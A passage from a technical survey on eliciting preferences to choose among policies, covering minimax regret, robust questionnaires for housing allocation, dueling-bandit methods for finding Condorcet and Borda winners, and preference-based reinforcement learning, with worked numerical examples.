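
The rule recommends C, although C has the lowest expected utility of the three. C is mediocre under $u_1$ and $u_2$, but its worst-case regret is 5 units, compared with 6 for both A and B.

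Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes minimax as the most widely used approach in the economic theory of policy choice that followed a 2004 paper by Charles Manski. The same reasoning applies here, although the unknown is what the person wants rather than what the policies do. Opocher also suggests interpreting maximum regret as the largest bill a policymaker could face if they had to compensate everyone for wrong decisions.

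### From answers to a guarantee

Linear utilities make the guarantee easy to compute. Suppose the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If the person prefers a policy with value vector (9, 2) to one with (6, 6), then $3w_1 - 4w_2 \ge 0$, and since $w_2 = 1 - w_1$, the weight on the first objective must be at least 4/7. With more objectives, the possible weights form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each error-free answer restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane, so the consistent set $C_T$ is the starting polytope intersected with T half-spaces.

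The system then compares each policy $\pi$ with each rival $\pi'$ and finds the most the person could lose by getting $\pi$ instead:

$$\max_{w \in C_T} \; w \cdot \big(v(\pi') - v(\pi)\big).$$

The largest possible loss from choosing policy $\pi$ over a given rival can be found with a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves small linear programs almost instantly. The largest of these losses over all rivals is the maximum regret of $\pi$. Computing the maximum regret of all 75 traffic-light settings in Amsterdam would require 5,550 linear programs, because each setting must be compared with the 74 others.

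The calculation also identifies the rival policy and the weights that produce the maximum regret. An official who doubts the guarantee can judge whether anyone could really hold the priorities these weights represent.

### Judging a question by its worst answer

The system can judge a question by working out the smallest maximum regret it could achieve after each of the two answers and taking the larger value. It can't average the two values without probabilities for the answers.

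| Question | After the first answer | After the second answer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | "A": recommend A, maximum regret 2 | "B": recommend B, maximum regret 0 | 2 |
| B or C? | "B": recommend B, maximum regret 2 | "C": recommend C, maximum regret 0 | 2 |
| A or C? | "A": recommend A, maximum regret 0 | "C": recommend C, maximum regret 3 | 3 |

One question therefore reduces the guaranteed maximum regret from 5 to 2. The question comparing B with C had the lowest expected value of information, but it ties for best by this measure because the system currently recommends C and the probability of each answer doesn't matter.

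The equivalence between the best question and the best menu also holds for maximum regret. If the person could choose from a menu of A and B, their regret would be at most 2, reached under $u_3$. The maximum would also be 2 for a menu of B and C, and 3 for A and C. The proof is the same as for expected utility and again assumes error-free answers.

Evaluating every question in this way takes a lot of computation. In the Amsterdam case, there are 2,775 pairs with two answers each, and each answer requires another 5,550 linear programs, about 31 million in total. In 2006, Boutilier, Patrascu, Poupart and Schuurmans proposed query rules that need less computation. Their system keeps a lower and an upper bound on each number in the utility function and asks whether one of these numbers exceeds a threshold, by having the person choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. Under their "halve largest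 gap" rule, the system picks the number with the widest gap between its bounds and asks whether it exceeds the midpoint. This steadily reduces uncertainty, but the system may ask about numbers that don't affect the decision.

Their "current solution" rule limits the questions to numbers that affect either the recommended policy or the rival that gives it its maximum regret. When the questions are about whole policies, the rule asks the person to compare those two. The system has already found the rival, so choosing the question takes no extra work. If the person prefers the recommended policy, that rival can no longer cause any regret. However, another rival may cause nearly as much regret, and then the guarantee barely improves.

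In the example, C is the recommended policy and its largest possible regret, 5, is relative to A. Under the current-solution rule, the system therefore asks about A and C, which is the worst of the three questions. This matters only if it is the last question, because with two questions the rule always leads to the best policy in this example, whichever pair the system starts with.

### Guaranteeing utility instead of limiting regret

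A system could instead recommend the policy with the highest worst-case utility. In the example this is also C, which is worth at least 5 under every function, while A could be worth only 2 and B nothing. The two criteria give different recommendations if the person compares A with B and chooses A, which leaves $u_1$ and $u_3$. Minimax regret then recommends A, whose regret is at most 2. Worst-case utility still recommends C, because C is worth at least 5 and A could be worth only 4. Compared with A, C gives the person 5 units less if $u_1$ is the true function and 2 more if $u_3$ is. Comparing A with B therefore has no value under worst-case utility, and the best question is B against C, which raises the guaranteed utility to 6.

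Vayanos and colleagues prove, more generally, that no set of questions can improve the guaranteed utility if the system can recommend any blend of its policies, for instance by drawing lots between them. In that case, there is a least favourable utility function under which even the best policy is worth no more than the current guarantee. The person might have that function, and if so, their answers would never rule it out. This difficulty doesn't arise with regret, because a system that learned the least favourable function could recommend the best policy for it, which has zero regret.

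Regret has a weakness too, because it depends on scale. The regret ratio instead depends on where zero lies. The table shows what each criterion recommends if we rescale or shift $u_3$ alone.

| Change to $u_3$ | Maximum regret | Maximum regret ratio | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C |
| Halve every utility | B | C | C |
| Add 10 to every utility | C | B | B |

The minimax-regret rule therefore needs no prior, but the meaning of a guarantee that regret is "at most 2" depends on the convention that fixes the scale.

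### Regret ratios with hundreds of objectives

Database researchers prefer the ratio. They usually apply it to a shortlist rather than a single recommendation, and measure how much worse the best option on the shortlist is than the best in the whole database. In an example from *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, a buyer's favourite house has a utility of 0.820 and the best house on the shortlist has a utility of 0.782, so the regret ratio is about 4.6%. All attributes in this work run from 0 to 1, so utility has the definite zero that the ratio requires.

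Most earlier interactive methods dealt with two to ten attributes. With hundreds, they often needed more than 1,000 rounds of questions. The new method assumes that the person cares about at most five attributes and gives the others zero weight. In a survey of 30 people choosing among cars, houses and basketball players, more than 80% said they considered five attributes or fewer. Each question describes the options by only a few attributes, and the person can reply that none of these attributes matters, which eliminates several at once. Under its default settings, the method finishes in fewer than 30 rounds.

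This is a large saving, but it comes almost entirely from assuming that the weights are sparse. That assumption seems right for house buyers, but a public agency with obligations to many groups usually can't give most of its objectives a weight of zero.

### Robust questions for a housing agency

Vayanos and colleagues designed their method for an agency of this kind. They fix the number of questions in advance and choose the questions for the sake of the final recommendation. In the version where the agency receives all T questions at once, the system solves

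$$\min_{\text{questions}} \; \max_{\text{answers}} \; \min_{\pi} \; \max_{w} \; \max_{\pi'} \; w \cdot \big(v(\pi') - v(\pi)\big).$$

The expression is easiest to read as a game between the system and an opponent. The system chooses the questions, and the opponent chooses the least helpful answers. The system then recommends a policy, and the opponent picks the weights and the rival policy that make the recommendation look worst. The weights must be consistent with the answers, allowing for small mistakes.

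Evaluating even one questionnaire is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance. To solve the problem, the system plans a separate recommendation for each possible pattern of answers (1,024 patterns for ten questions). Linear-programming duality then removes the opponent's choice of weights by replacing a maximisation with an equivalent minimisation. Yes-or-no variables record which policies appear in each question. The result is one very large mixed-binary linear program, a type of problem for which commercial solvers exist.

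To keep the problem manageable, the solver starts with only a few answer patterns. It finds the best questions for those patterns, searches for the pattern that gives those questions the worst result, adds it, and repeats until no pattern makes the result worse. It also fixes the order of the questions, because the same ten questions can be arranged in 3.6 million equivalent ways. Together these steps made the solver 135 times faster on average. Choosing ten questions for the worst-case-utility version still took over two hours.

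Asking questions one at a time should lead to better recommendations, since each question can depend on the earlier answers, but the problem is much harder to solve exactly. Vayanos and colleagues therefore use a one-step rule, which takes less than a second per question.

Choosing questions carefully helped a great deal on simulated data. In the all-at-once version with worst-case utility, one well-chosen question gave a better guarantee than ten random ones (0.62 against 0.56, where 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge). The gain was smaller for maximum regret. The paper claims a reduction by a factor of two, but its reported averages, 0.51 against 0.66 for random questions, show a reduction of about a quarter.

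The next table compares methods that ask one question at a time. All figures are averages over 50 simulated people, several datasets and different numbers of questions.

| How the system chooses questions | Guaranteed regret (normalised) | True rank of the recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| To minimise maximum regret | 0.31 | 1.72 |
| Bayesian method of Sauré and Vielma | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| Method of Bertsimas and O'Hair | 0.53 | 2.74 |
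| At random | 0.54 | 2.56 |
| Polyhedral method of Toubia and others | 0.59 | 2.65 |

The robust method leads most clearly on guaranteed regret, which it alone was built to minimise. Its lead over the Bayesian method in true rank is modest. In the corresponding test for worst-case utility, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after ten questions, with an average true rank of 4.00 against 4.32, but its worst recommendations were much worse (an average worst rank of 19.4 against 13.9). This is roughly what we should expect if protecting against bad outcomes makes typical ones slightly worse.

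The application to Los Angeles starts from an existing guideline. Homeless people answer a 34-question survey that gives them a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Those who score 12 or more should get permanent supportive housing, those who score 7 or less should get short-term rental help, and those in between may get either. Following the guideline would require more housing than exists. Black clients also return to homelessness at almost twice the rate of white clients, although the two groups receive resources at equal rates.

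Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 communities to design 25 alternative policies, each a small decision tree that assigns people to types of help. They described each policy by 17 numbers: the share of people still housed after a year, two measures of the tree's simplicity, and 14 measures of fairness by race, age and gender. Because nobody had tried these policies, they estimated the outcomes statistically from past cases.

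After seven questions, the system consistently found the best of the 25 policies for simulated agencies that answered without error. When the agencies made mistakes, it found a policy ranked sixth or better. Seven answers cannot determine 17 weights, but the system only had to tell 25 policies apart. However, no real officials took part, and the simulated agencies all had the linear utilities that the method assumes. A follow-up, *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm* (2023), tested the method on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. That study used worst-case utility rather than maximum regret.

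### Shrinking the set of weights

Polyhedral methods, an older family of query rules from marketing research, are designed to shrink the consistent set as quickly as possible without considering which policies are available. In the method that Toubia and others published in 2004, the system finds the analytic centre of the polytope, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its distances from the faces. It then looks for two options whose comparison would cut through this point at roughly a right angle to the polytope's longest direction. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses the analytic centre in the same way to learn a person's attitude to risk.

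Researchers had never proved that this procedure eventually narrows the set to a single point. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* proves it for a modified version, which makes cuts at right angles to one another through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the polytope. Each round shrinks the width of the set by at least a constant factor. But a round takes one question per free weight, or 16 questions for 17 objectives, so a ten-question interview would not complete the first round. The method also constructs hypothetical options to produce these cuts.

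Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, apply an idea much like "halve largest gap" to utility for money. Their method finds the amount whose utility is most uncertain and asks a question that halves the range of possible utilities for that amount. They prove that the method converges to the true utility function.

Convergence matters if somebody will reuse the utility function for later decisions, but pursuing it for a single choice can lead the system to ask the wrong questions. In the comparison above, the polyhedral method gave a worse guarantee than random questions, presumably because many of its cuts ruled out weights without separating the leading candidates.

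### Unlikely utility functions

The rule recommends C in the example only because of $u_3$. Without $u_3$, B would have a maximum regret of 2 and would be the clear choice. The Bayesian gave $u_3$ a probability of 10%, but the rule would still recommend C if the probability were one in a million. By the Bayesian's figures, choosing C lowers expected utility by 2.1 units.

Linear utilities make the problem worse. A linear function over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the weights that determine maximum regret are extreme. If the system starts from all non-negative weights that sum to one, each corner puts all the weight on a single objective. In the housing case, one corner describes an agency that cares only about minimizing the number of branches in the decision tree.

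Opocher acknowledges the same weakness in the economic literature, where the worst case is often degenerate and implausible in practice, and suggests updating it once data have ruled some possibilities out. Interactive elicitation already does this after every answer. Chen and colleagues also warn that worst-case decisions may be too conservative when the set is large, and recommend asking questions to shrink it. In the example, one comparison of B with C is enough to either rule out $u_3$ or show that it is the person's true function, in which case the caution was justified. The objection is much stronger when few questions are allowed relative to the number of objectives, because many extreme corners will then remain after the last question. The agency could rule some of them out beforehand, for example by stating that survival counts for at least a tenth of the total weight, and such limits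 are much easier to defend than a full prior.

The recommendation can also depend on policies that the system doesn't recommend. If a court struck down B, the maximum regret of A would fall from 6 to 3, because A's regret is largest relative to B. C would still have a maximum regret of 5, so the system would switch from C to A. Somebody who controls the list of policies could therefore steer a minimax-regret recommendation by adding a policy that has no chance of being chosen. Under expected utility, removing a policy that isn't recommended never changes the recommendation.

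### One wrong answer

A guarantee based on error-free answers fails badly when an answer is wrong. Suppose the person's true function is $u_3$ and they say "B" by mistake when comparing A with B. The system discards $u_1$ and $u_3$, recommends B and reports a maximum regret of zero, but the person loses 6 units, the largest loss in the table. A Bayesian system that allowed for mistakes could still have corrected the error using later answers.

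The system can allow for a limited amount of inconsistency. Suppose the person may answer wrongly whenever two policies differ by no more than 2 units. Then "B" leaves both $u_1$ and $u_2$ possible, and the system recommends B with a maximum regret of 2, which is correct for either. This margin does not worsen the question's guarantee, because the worse of the two answers already gave a maximum regret of 2. If we widen the margin to 3, comparing A with B still guarantees 2. But when comparing B with C, the answer "C" would now exclude nothing, so the guarantee for that question rises back to 5. The two questions tied when answers were assumed to be perfect, but the wider margin gives a reason to prefer asking about A and B. Even this margin would not protect somebody with $u_3$ who said "B", since they prefer A by 4 units.

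Bertsimas and O'Hair limit the number of wrong answers instead. Vayanos and colleagues object that this lets a person be wrong even when one policy is far better than the other, and prefer a limit on the total size of the errors. If the person's valuations vary with a Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$, they suggest a limit of

$$\Gamma = 2\sigma\sqrt{T}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2p-1),$$

where $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse error function and $p$ is the desired probability that the errors stay within the limit. For ten questions, $\sigma = 0.025$ and $p = 0.95$, the limit is about 0.18. The guarantee then holds only with a stated probability, so some of the probabilistic modelling that the rule was meant to avoid comes back, although it now concerns the person's mistakes and not their values. In the housing case, using the wrong $\sigma$ changed normalised regret by an average of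 0.03 when the system asked all its questions at once and by 0.01 or less when it asked them one at a time.

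## Recommending the policy that wins its comparisons

Expected utility and minimax regret both require a value vector for every policy and an assumption about how the person's utility depends on it. Sometimes we have neither. People can say which of two T-shirt designs they prefer, but nobody can list the numbers that determine their choice. Even in the housing problem, the 17 numbers that describe each policy may leave out something the agency cares about. A system can avoid both requirements by recording only which policy won each comparison and recommending one that wins.

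### Keeping the winner

The simplest rule is to show the person two policies, keep the one they prefer and compare it with a policy they haven't seen yet. After T questions, the system recommends the policy it has kept. If the person makes no mistakes, this is the best of the T + 1 policies shown. If the policies are shown in random order, the best of all K policies is among them with probability (T + 1)/K, which is 21% for 100 policies and 20 questions.

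No rule that uses only wins can improve on this probability. T comparisons can connect at most T + 1 policies into one group, and the answers contain no information about how that group compares with policies outside it. The chance that the group contains the best policy is therefore its share of all the policies.

The champion has only a 21% chance of being the best policy, but it ranks between fourth and fifth on average and has a 70% chance of being in the top five. Value vectors help a great deal when they are available. In the housing simulations, seven error-free answers were enough to find the best of 25 policies using value vectors, whereas keeping the winner of each of seven comparisons would find it only 32% of the time.

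Mistakes do more damage because the best policy, once it appears, has to win every remaining comparison, and there may be 20. If it wins each one with probability 90%, the chance of recommending it falls from 21% to 8%. A knockout tournament is less sensitive to mistakes. With 16 policies, both formats take 15 questions, but in a knockout the best policy has to win only four times. The knockout recommends it 66% of the time, compared with 46% for keeping the winner.

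To do much better, the system has to ask about the same policies repeatedly and count wins. It then needs a definition of "best" based on win rates.

### Condorcet winners and Borda winners

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that policy $i$ wins a comparison with policy $j$. A Condorcet winner beats every other policy more than half the time, so $p_{ij} > 1/2$ for every $j$. A Borda winner has the highest average win rate, or Borda score:

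$$s_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}.$$

The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can be different policies. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which one policy, the Condorcet winner, beats every other policy 51% of the time. A second policy, the Borda winner, wins 49% of its comparisons with the first and always beats all the others. Jamieson and colleagues argue that if these were T-shirt designs put to a vote, the second should clearly win. The Borda winner is also easier to identify, because the Condorcet winner's status depends on margins of one percentage point, and estimating a single win rate that precisely takes almost 10,000 comparisons.

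The two winners can also differ in less extreme cases. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a choice among ways of assigning candidates to positions, where the Borda winner scores 0.64 and the Condorcet winner scores 0.615.

The three-policy example behaves similarly if we treat the three utility functions as groups in a crowd, where 51% of people have $u_1$, 39% have $u_2$ and 10% have $u_3$. (The original 50% and 40% would leave A and C tied.) The system asks a random person each time, and each person answers without error.

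| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 61% | 51% | 56% |
| B | 39% | – | 90% | 64.5% |
| C | 49% | 10% | – | 29.5% |

A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. Multiplying every utility under $u_1$ by three would not change this table, so these rules avoid the scale problem that affects expected utility and regret. The drawback is that a strong preference counts no more than a weak one.

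Each definition has a further weakness. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Jamieson and colleagues found that a web-search dataset they used had none. A Borda winner always exists, but it depends on which other policies are on the list. Removing C from the table would make A the Borda winner, even though C had no chance of winning. A Condorcet winner remains the winner when a losing policy is removed.

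### When both agree with utility

The disagreement disappears if a single utility function and a single response curve produce all the answers. Suppose that

$$p_{ij} = F\big(U(i) - U(j)\big),$$

where $F$ is strictly increasing and $F(0) = 1/2$. The logistic and probit models both have this form. Let $b$ be the policy with the highest true utility, and assume there is no tie.

For any other policy $j$, the difference $U(b) - U(j)$ is positive, so $p_{bj} > 1/2$ and $b$ is the Condorcet winner. To compare the Borda scores of $b$ and $j$, take any third policy $k$. Since $U(b) - U(k)$ is larger than $U(j) - U(k)$, $b$ beats $k$ more often than $j$ does, and $b$ also beats $j$ more often than $j$ beats $b$. Every term in $b$'s average is therefore larger than the matching term in $j$'s, so $b$ is also the Borda winner.

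This holds even if the system doesn't know $U$ or $F$, so for one consistent person, counting wins leads to the right policy even if nobody can write down the objectives. The proof fails for a crowd whose members want different things, and for an individual who judges different pairs by different standards, such as cost in one comparison and fairness in another.

### Using random opponents

A policy's Borda score is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from the other policies. The system can estimate this score by asking questions that compare the policy with random opponents, recording 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each policy then behaves like an arm in an ordinary bandit problem, with its Borda score as the unknown average reward, so the system can use any method for best-arm identification.

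The number of questions depends on the gaps between Borda scores. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, if all win rates lie between 3/8 and 5/8, any method that finds the Borda winner with error probability at most $\alpha \le 0.15$ needs on average at least

$$\frac{1}{90} \,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}\, \sum_{i \ne 1} \frac{1}{(s_1 - s_i)^2}$$

comparisons, where policy 1 is the winner. Halving every gap quadruples this number. The constant is very cautious, however. For eight policies, with seven trailing by 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, the formula requires only 18 comparisons, far fewer than any known method would need.

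Choosing opponents at random wastes questions when the leading policies differ only against a few particular rivals. Jamieson and colleagues compare two tables of win rates with essentially the same Borda gaps. A system that knows the table but not which policy is which needs about $K \log K$ comparisons when a few opponents separate the top two policies, and about $K^2$ when the difference is spread thinly over all of them. They designed a method that looks for these informative opponents during the comparisons. Their lower bound implies that the method can't help on every table, so it needs fewer comparisons only if the real data has this structure.

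### Sequential halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) proposed methods for a fixed budget and for a fixed level of confidence. The fixed-budget method, sequential halving, divides the budget equally among rounds and eliminates the worse half of the policies after each one. With 8 policies and a budget of 240, there are three rounds of 80 comparisons each.

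Suppose one policy beats each of the other seven 70% of the time, and those seven are evenly matched. The best policy has a Borda score of 0.70, and each of the others has 0.47. The last column shows the chance of eliminating the best policy in each round if it has survived so far, assuming that answers are independent and the system uses only the new answers in each round.

| Round | Policies at the start | Comparisons per policy | Policies kept | Chance of losing the best |
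|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 1 | 2% |

In each comparison, the system draws the opponent from all seven other policies, including those already eliminated, so that the Borda scores keep the same meaning throughout. The method recommends the best policy about 86% of the time. Giving every policy 30 comparisons and picking the one with the most wins would succeed about 85% of the time, so halving hardly helps here. It helps more when some policies are clearly bad, because the system can drop them after ten comparisons each and use the rest on the better policies.

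To state the general guarantee, number the policies from best to worst by Borda score and let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between policy $i$ and the best. The hardness of the problem is

$$H = \max_{i \ge 2} \frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Detecting a gap of $\Delta_i$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$, and there are $i$ policies at least that close to the top (counting the best itself). The maximum picks out the most demanding group. Karnin and colleagues prove that

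$$P(\text{wrong recommendation}) \le 3 \log_2 K \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{T}{8 H \log_2 K}\right).$$

The proof considers one round at a time. If $m$ policies remain, each gets $t = T/(m \log_2 K)$ comparisons, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that a policy with gap $\Delta$ matches or beats the best policy is at most $\exp(-t\Delta^2/2)$. The best policy is eliminated only if about half of the remaining policies match or beat it. Even if we ignore the strongest quarter, at least a third of the others must have done so, and the probability of that is at most three times the largest chance for any one of them. Substituting $t$ gives the exponent, and summing over the rounds gives the factor $\log_2 K$.

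In the example, $H$ is about 153. With 240 comparisons the bound is 8.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. It drops below 1 only after about 8,100 comparisons and reaches 5% after about 19,000. The bound correctly describes how difficulty grows with the number of policies and how closely matched they are, but it is too loose to be useful for choosing $T$. Karnin and colleagues show that their guarantees are within a doubly logarithmic factor of the theoretical limit. That factor grows extremely slowly, but the result gives little information about the constants. Stephens (2022) reanalysed the method and obtained new guarantees.

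A knockout tournament is considerably better in this example. It can use the same three rounds of 80 comparisons, with 20 for each of the four pairs in the first round, 40 for each semi-final and 80 for the final. The best policy wins about 96% of the time. Direct comparisons are more informative here because the best policy beats each rival 70% of the time, while comparing Borda scores means estimating two noisy averages that differ by only 0.23. But this depends on the best policy clearly beating every rival. If the crowd's majority preferences form a cycle, the result of a knockout depends on the draw.

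### Finding a Condorcet winner

The system can show that a policy is the Condorcet winner by showing either that it beats every other policy or that every other policy loses to at least one policy. Saad and colleagues give a method that can use either approach and assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists.

Their fixed-budget method drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the policies in each round. A policy's score has two parts. The first is an estimate of how badly the policy loses to a strong opponent, which the system finds by searching all the policies for one that beats it heavily. The second is an estimate of how the policy does against its harder opponents among the survivors. The Condorcet winner loses to no other policy, so both parts tend to favour it.

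Suppose that, among eight policies, policy 1 beats policy 2 80% of the time but beats each of the other six only 51% of the time. Policy 2 beats each of those six 80% of the time. Write $\Delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - 1/2$ for the margin in a comparison. Showing directly that policy 1 beats everybody has a cost of

$$H_{\text{cw}} = \sum_{i \ne 1} \frac{1}{\Delta_{1i}^2} = \frac{1}{0.3^2} + \frac{6}{0.01^2} \approx 60{,}000.$$

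On the second route, the system only needs to show that each of the other seven policies loses heavily to some opponent. Verifying these defeats takes $7/0.3^2 \approx 78$ questions, and finding the right opponents takes about 710. The total is under 800, although both figures omit constants and logarithms.

This saving isn't available when one consistent person gives the answers. If the answers come from a single utility function and response curve, every losing policy loses most heavily to the best policy. Policy 1 would then have to beat the other six even more often than policy 2 does. Saad and colleagues show that $H_{\text{cw}}$ is already essentially the right measure of how many questions are needed in such cases when the system can ask until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. The new method is therefore mainly of interest for crowds and for people whose answers don't come from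 one utility function.

For a fixed budget, Saad and colleagues prove two bounds. The first uses the direct route:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le 27 K \ln K \ln T \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{c\,T}{\ln T \,\ln K \, H_{\text{cw}}}\right).$$

The value of the constant $c$ isn't given, so we can't work out the error probability for any particular $T$. With eight policies and 1,000 comparisons, the factor in front of the exponential is about 3,100. The method returns an arbitrary policy if the budget is below $8K \log_{8/7} K$, which is about 1,000 comparisons for eight policies.

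The second bound uses the other route, which requires part of the budget for finding suitable opponents. This part is a constant times the search complexity times the sixth power of its logarithm. In the example, this is about 44 million comparisons if the constant is 1. The theoretical saving therefore doesn't give a usable guarantee for an interview, although the method may do much better in practice than the proof shows.

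The paper's main simulations test the version of the new method that stops at a chosen level of confidence. With hundreds of policies, it needed far fewer comparisons than an older method called Explore–Verify, but with 64 policies, Explore–Verify was sometimes competitive. The simulations used smaller constants than the very cautious ones in the theory. It remains unclear how well the fixed-budget version works with a few hundred comparisons.

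All these bounds concern the probability of missing the winner, but a slightly worse policy is often good enough. For a variant of sequential halving, Saad and colleagues also bound the probability of choosing an option that is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the $m$-th best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $K/(m\varepsilon^2)$, so accepting any option within $\varepsilon$ of the fifth best takes about a fifth as many as requiring one within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

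### Racing control policies

So far, comparisons have described each policy by its expected outcomes. But a controller or treatment rule can produce a different result each time it runs. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, compare such policies through sample runs. One policy beats another if a random run of the first is preferred to a random run of the second more often than the reverse. If neither run is preferred, each policy gets half a win.

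Their racing algorithm runs every policy once per round and compares each run of one policy with each run of another. After $n$ runs of each, it has $n^2$ comparisons per pair and a confidence interval around the estimated win rate:

$$\hat p_{ij} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\alpha}},$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the maximum number of runs per policy and $\alpha$ is the permitted error probability. Once the interval excludes 1/2, the algorithm treats the result for that pair as settled. It ranks policies by how many others they beat, known as the Copeland score, and stops running a policy when further runs can't affect the selection.

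This ranking still works when majority preferences form a cycle. The Smith set is the smallest group of policies whose members each beat every policy outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that policy. The policies with the highest Copeland scores are always in the Smith set, so with enough runs the algorithm recommends a member of the set with high probability.

With 8 policies, a limit of 300 runs and a 5% error probability, showing that a policy with a 70% win rate against another is better takes about 170 runs of each, even if the estimated win rate is exactly right. (The paper's theorem gives half as many, but the confidence interval would then still include 1/2.) That means 170 × 170 = 28,900 comparisons for a single pair, which a computer can make instantly but which are too many to ask of a person.

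Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated cancer treatment, where a policy sets the drug dose each month for six months based on tumour size and the toxicity of the treatment so far. Earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60, a number that is hard to defend. The new method ranks any run in which the patient survives above any run in which they die. If both patients survive, one run ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on both final tumour size and worst toxicity.

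The racing algorithm was the selection step in a larger search that repeatedly generated seven candidate policies and kept the best three. After 10,000 simulated treatments, no competing method gave both smaller tumours and lower toxicity. In a second version with a lower risk of death, methods that learned from preferences achieved the best survival rates, although they scored no better on the numerical reward than random or constant doses. This is good evidence that the reward described the goal poorly. It is weaker evidence about eliciting preferences, because a fixed rule made all the comparisons, not a doctor or patient.

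### Who can answer 240 questions?

A method that needs 240 comparisons, let alone thousands, is of little use for interviewing one person, since participants in the heart transplant study answered only about 40. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that comparisons by a human expert may be costly, and suggest training a model to make some of them instead.

A crowd can easily provide enough answers, since 24 people answering ten questions each make 240 comparisons. But a crowd's favourite may be a bad choice for an individual. In the table of win rates, A is the Condorcet winner, but 39% of the people would get a utility of 2 from A and 8 from B. A crowd is appropriate when the choice should follow a group's views, as with a public T-shirt vote, but it is a poor substitute for the committee or patient who has to make the decision.

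An automated judge, such as the rule in the cancer simulation, almost removes the limit on the number of questions, but somebody must first write down the preferences it applies or train it on enough human answers. Using one makes sense when people can say which of two runs is better but can't write a numerical reward. It doesn't help somebody who can't yet say how they would settle the difficult cases.

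The objection is weakest when there are few candidates and the person rarely makes mistakes. With eight policies, a system can run a knockout tournament of seven matches, asking three questions per match and going with the majority answer, for a total of 21 questions. If the best policy has a 90% chance of winning each question, it wins the tournament 92% of the time. If that chance is only 70%, it wins 48% of the time. Both figures assume that the person doesn't repeat an earlier mistake just because the same pair comes up again.

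Longer lists require too many questions even if every answer is correct. To be sure of the best of the 75 traffic-light settings in Amsterdam from wins alone, a system would need 74 answers, more than three times as many as either expert gave.

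## Learning the whole utility function, or only enough to choose

A record of wins doesn't help rank policies that nobody has compared. A system that knows the person's utility function can rank any policy with a known value vector, including policies that nobody has designed yet. Some researchers therefore think the questions should recover the function, and that a computer should then find the policy that maximises it. But the person may then spend time on questions that make no difference to the current choice.

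### Why a good choice doesn't reveal the weights

Suppose two policies have value vectors (6, 5) and (5, 6), and the person's weights are non-negative and sum to one. Whichever policy the system recommends, the person loses at most 1 unit, so the system can guarantee a maximum regret of 1 without asking any questions. Later, two new policies with value vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) replace the old ones. The person can now lose up to 10 units, and the system has learned nothing that would help it choose. Zilberstein and colleagues argue more generally that a small regret on one set of policies need not carry over to another set.

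An accurate estimate of the weights does carry over. Scale the true weights $w$ and the estimate $\hat w$ to length one, and suppose the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$. For any outcome profile $x$ of length one, the estimated utility is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true utility:

$$|\hat w \cdot x - w \cdot x| \;\le\; \|\hat w - w\|\,\|x\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

If the system recommends the policy with the highest estimated utility, it has at worst underestimated the best policy by $\varepsilon$ and overestimated the recommended one by $\varepsilon$. Simple regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ for any list of such profiles, whenever somebody draws it up. (For longer value vectors, the bound grows in proportion to their length.)

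Choosing well requires learning the whole utility function if every profile of length one is a candidate. A person with weights $w$ then likes the profile $w$ best, and their regret from getting $\hat w$ instead is $1 - \hat w \cdot w$, which equals half the squared distance between the two vectors. So a system has to learn the weights to keep regret low over all conceivable outcomes, but it doesn't have to when choosing from a short list of candidates.

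Utility functions also make it possible to combine several people's preferences. Suppose one person has the function $u_1$ from the three-policy example and another has $u_2$. The first person's favourite policy is A, and the second's is B. B is the better compromise, because choosing it over A gives the first person 2 fewer units of utility but the second person 6 more. A system that stops asking questions once it has identified each person's favourite can't determine this.

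Adding up utilities in this way requires a common scale, which the answers don't provide. If one person's weights are (1, 0) and another's are (0.5, 0.5), averaging them gives the first objective a weight of 0.75. If the system first scales both vectors to length one, which changes neither person's preferences, the first objective gets 0.71 of the total weight. The difference is small, but whoever chooses the scaling decides how much influence each person has.

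### Preferences about a whole transplant system

Zilberstein and colleagues tried this approach on the allocation of donor hearts in the United States, where the current rules are under review. Each question showed two hypothetical results of running the whole system, described by six numbers:

- the average life years gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
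- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate among patients who are biologically hard to match
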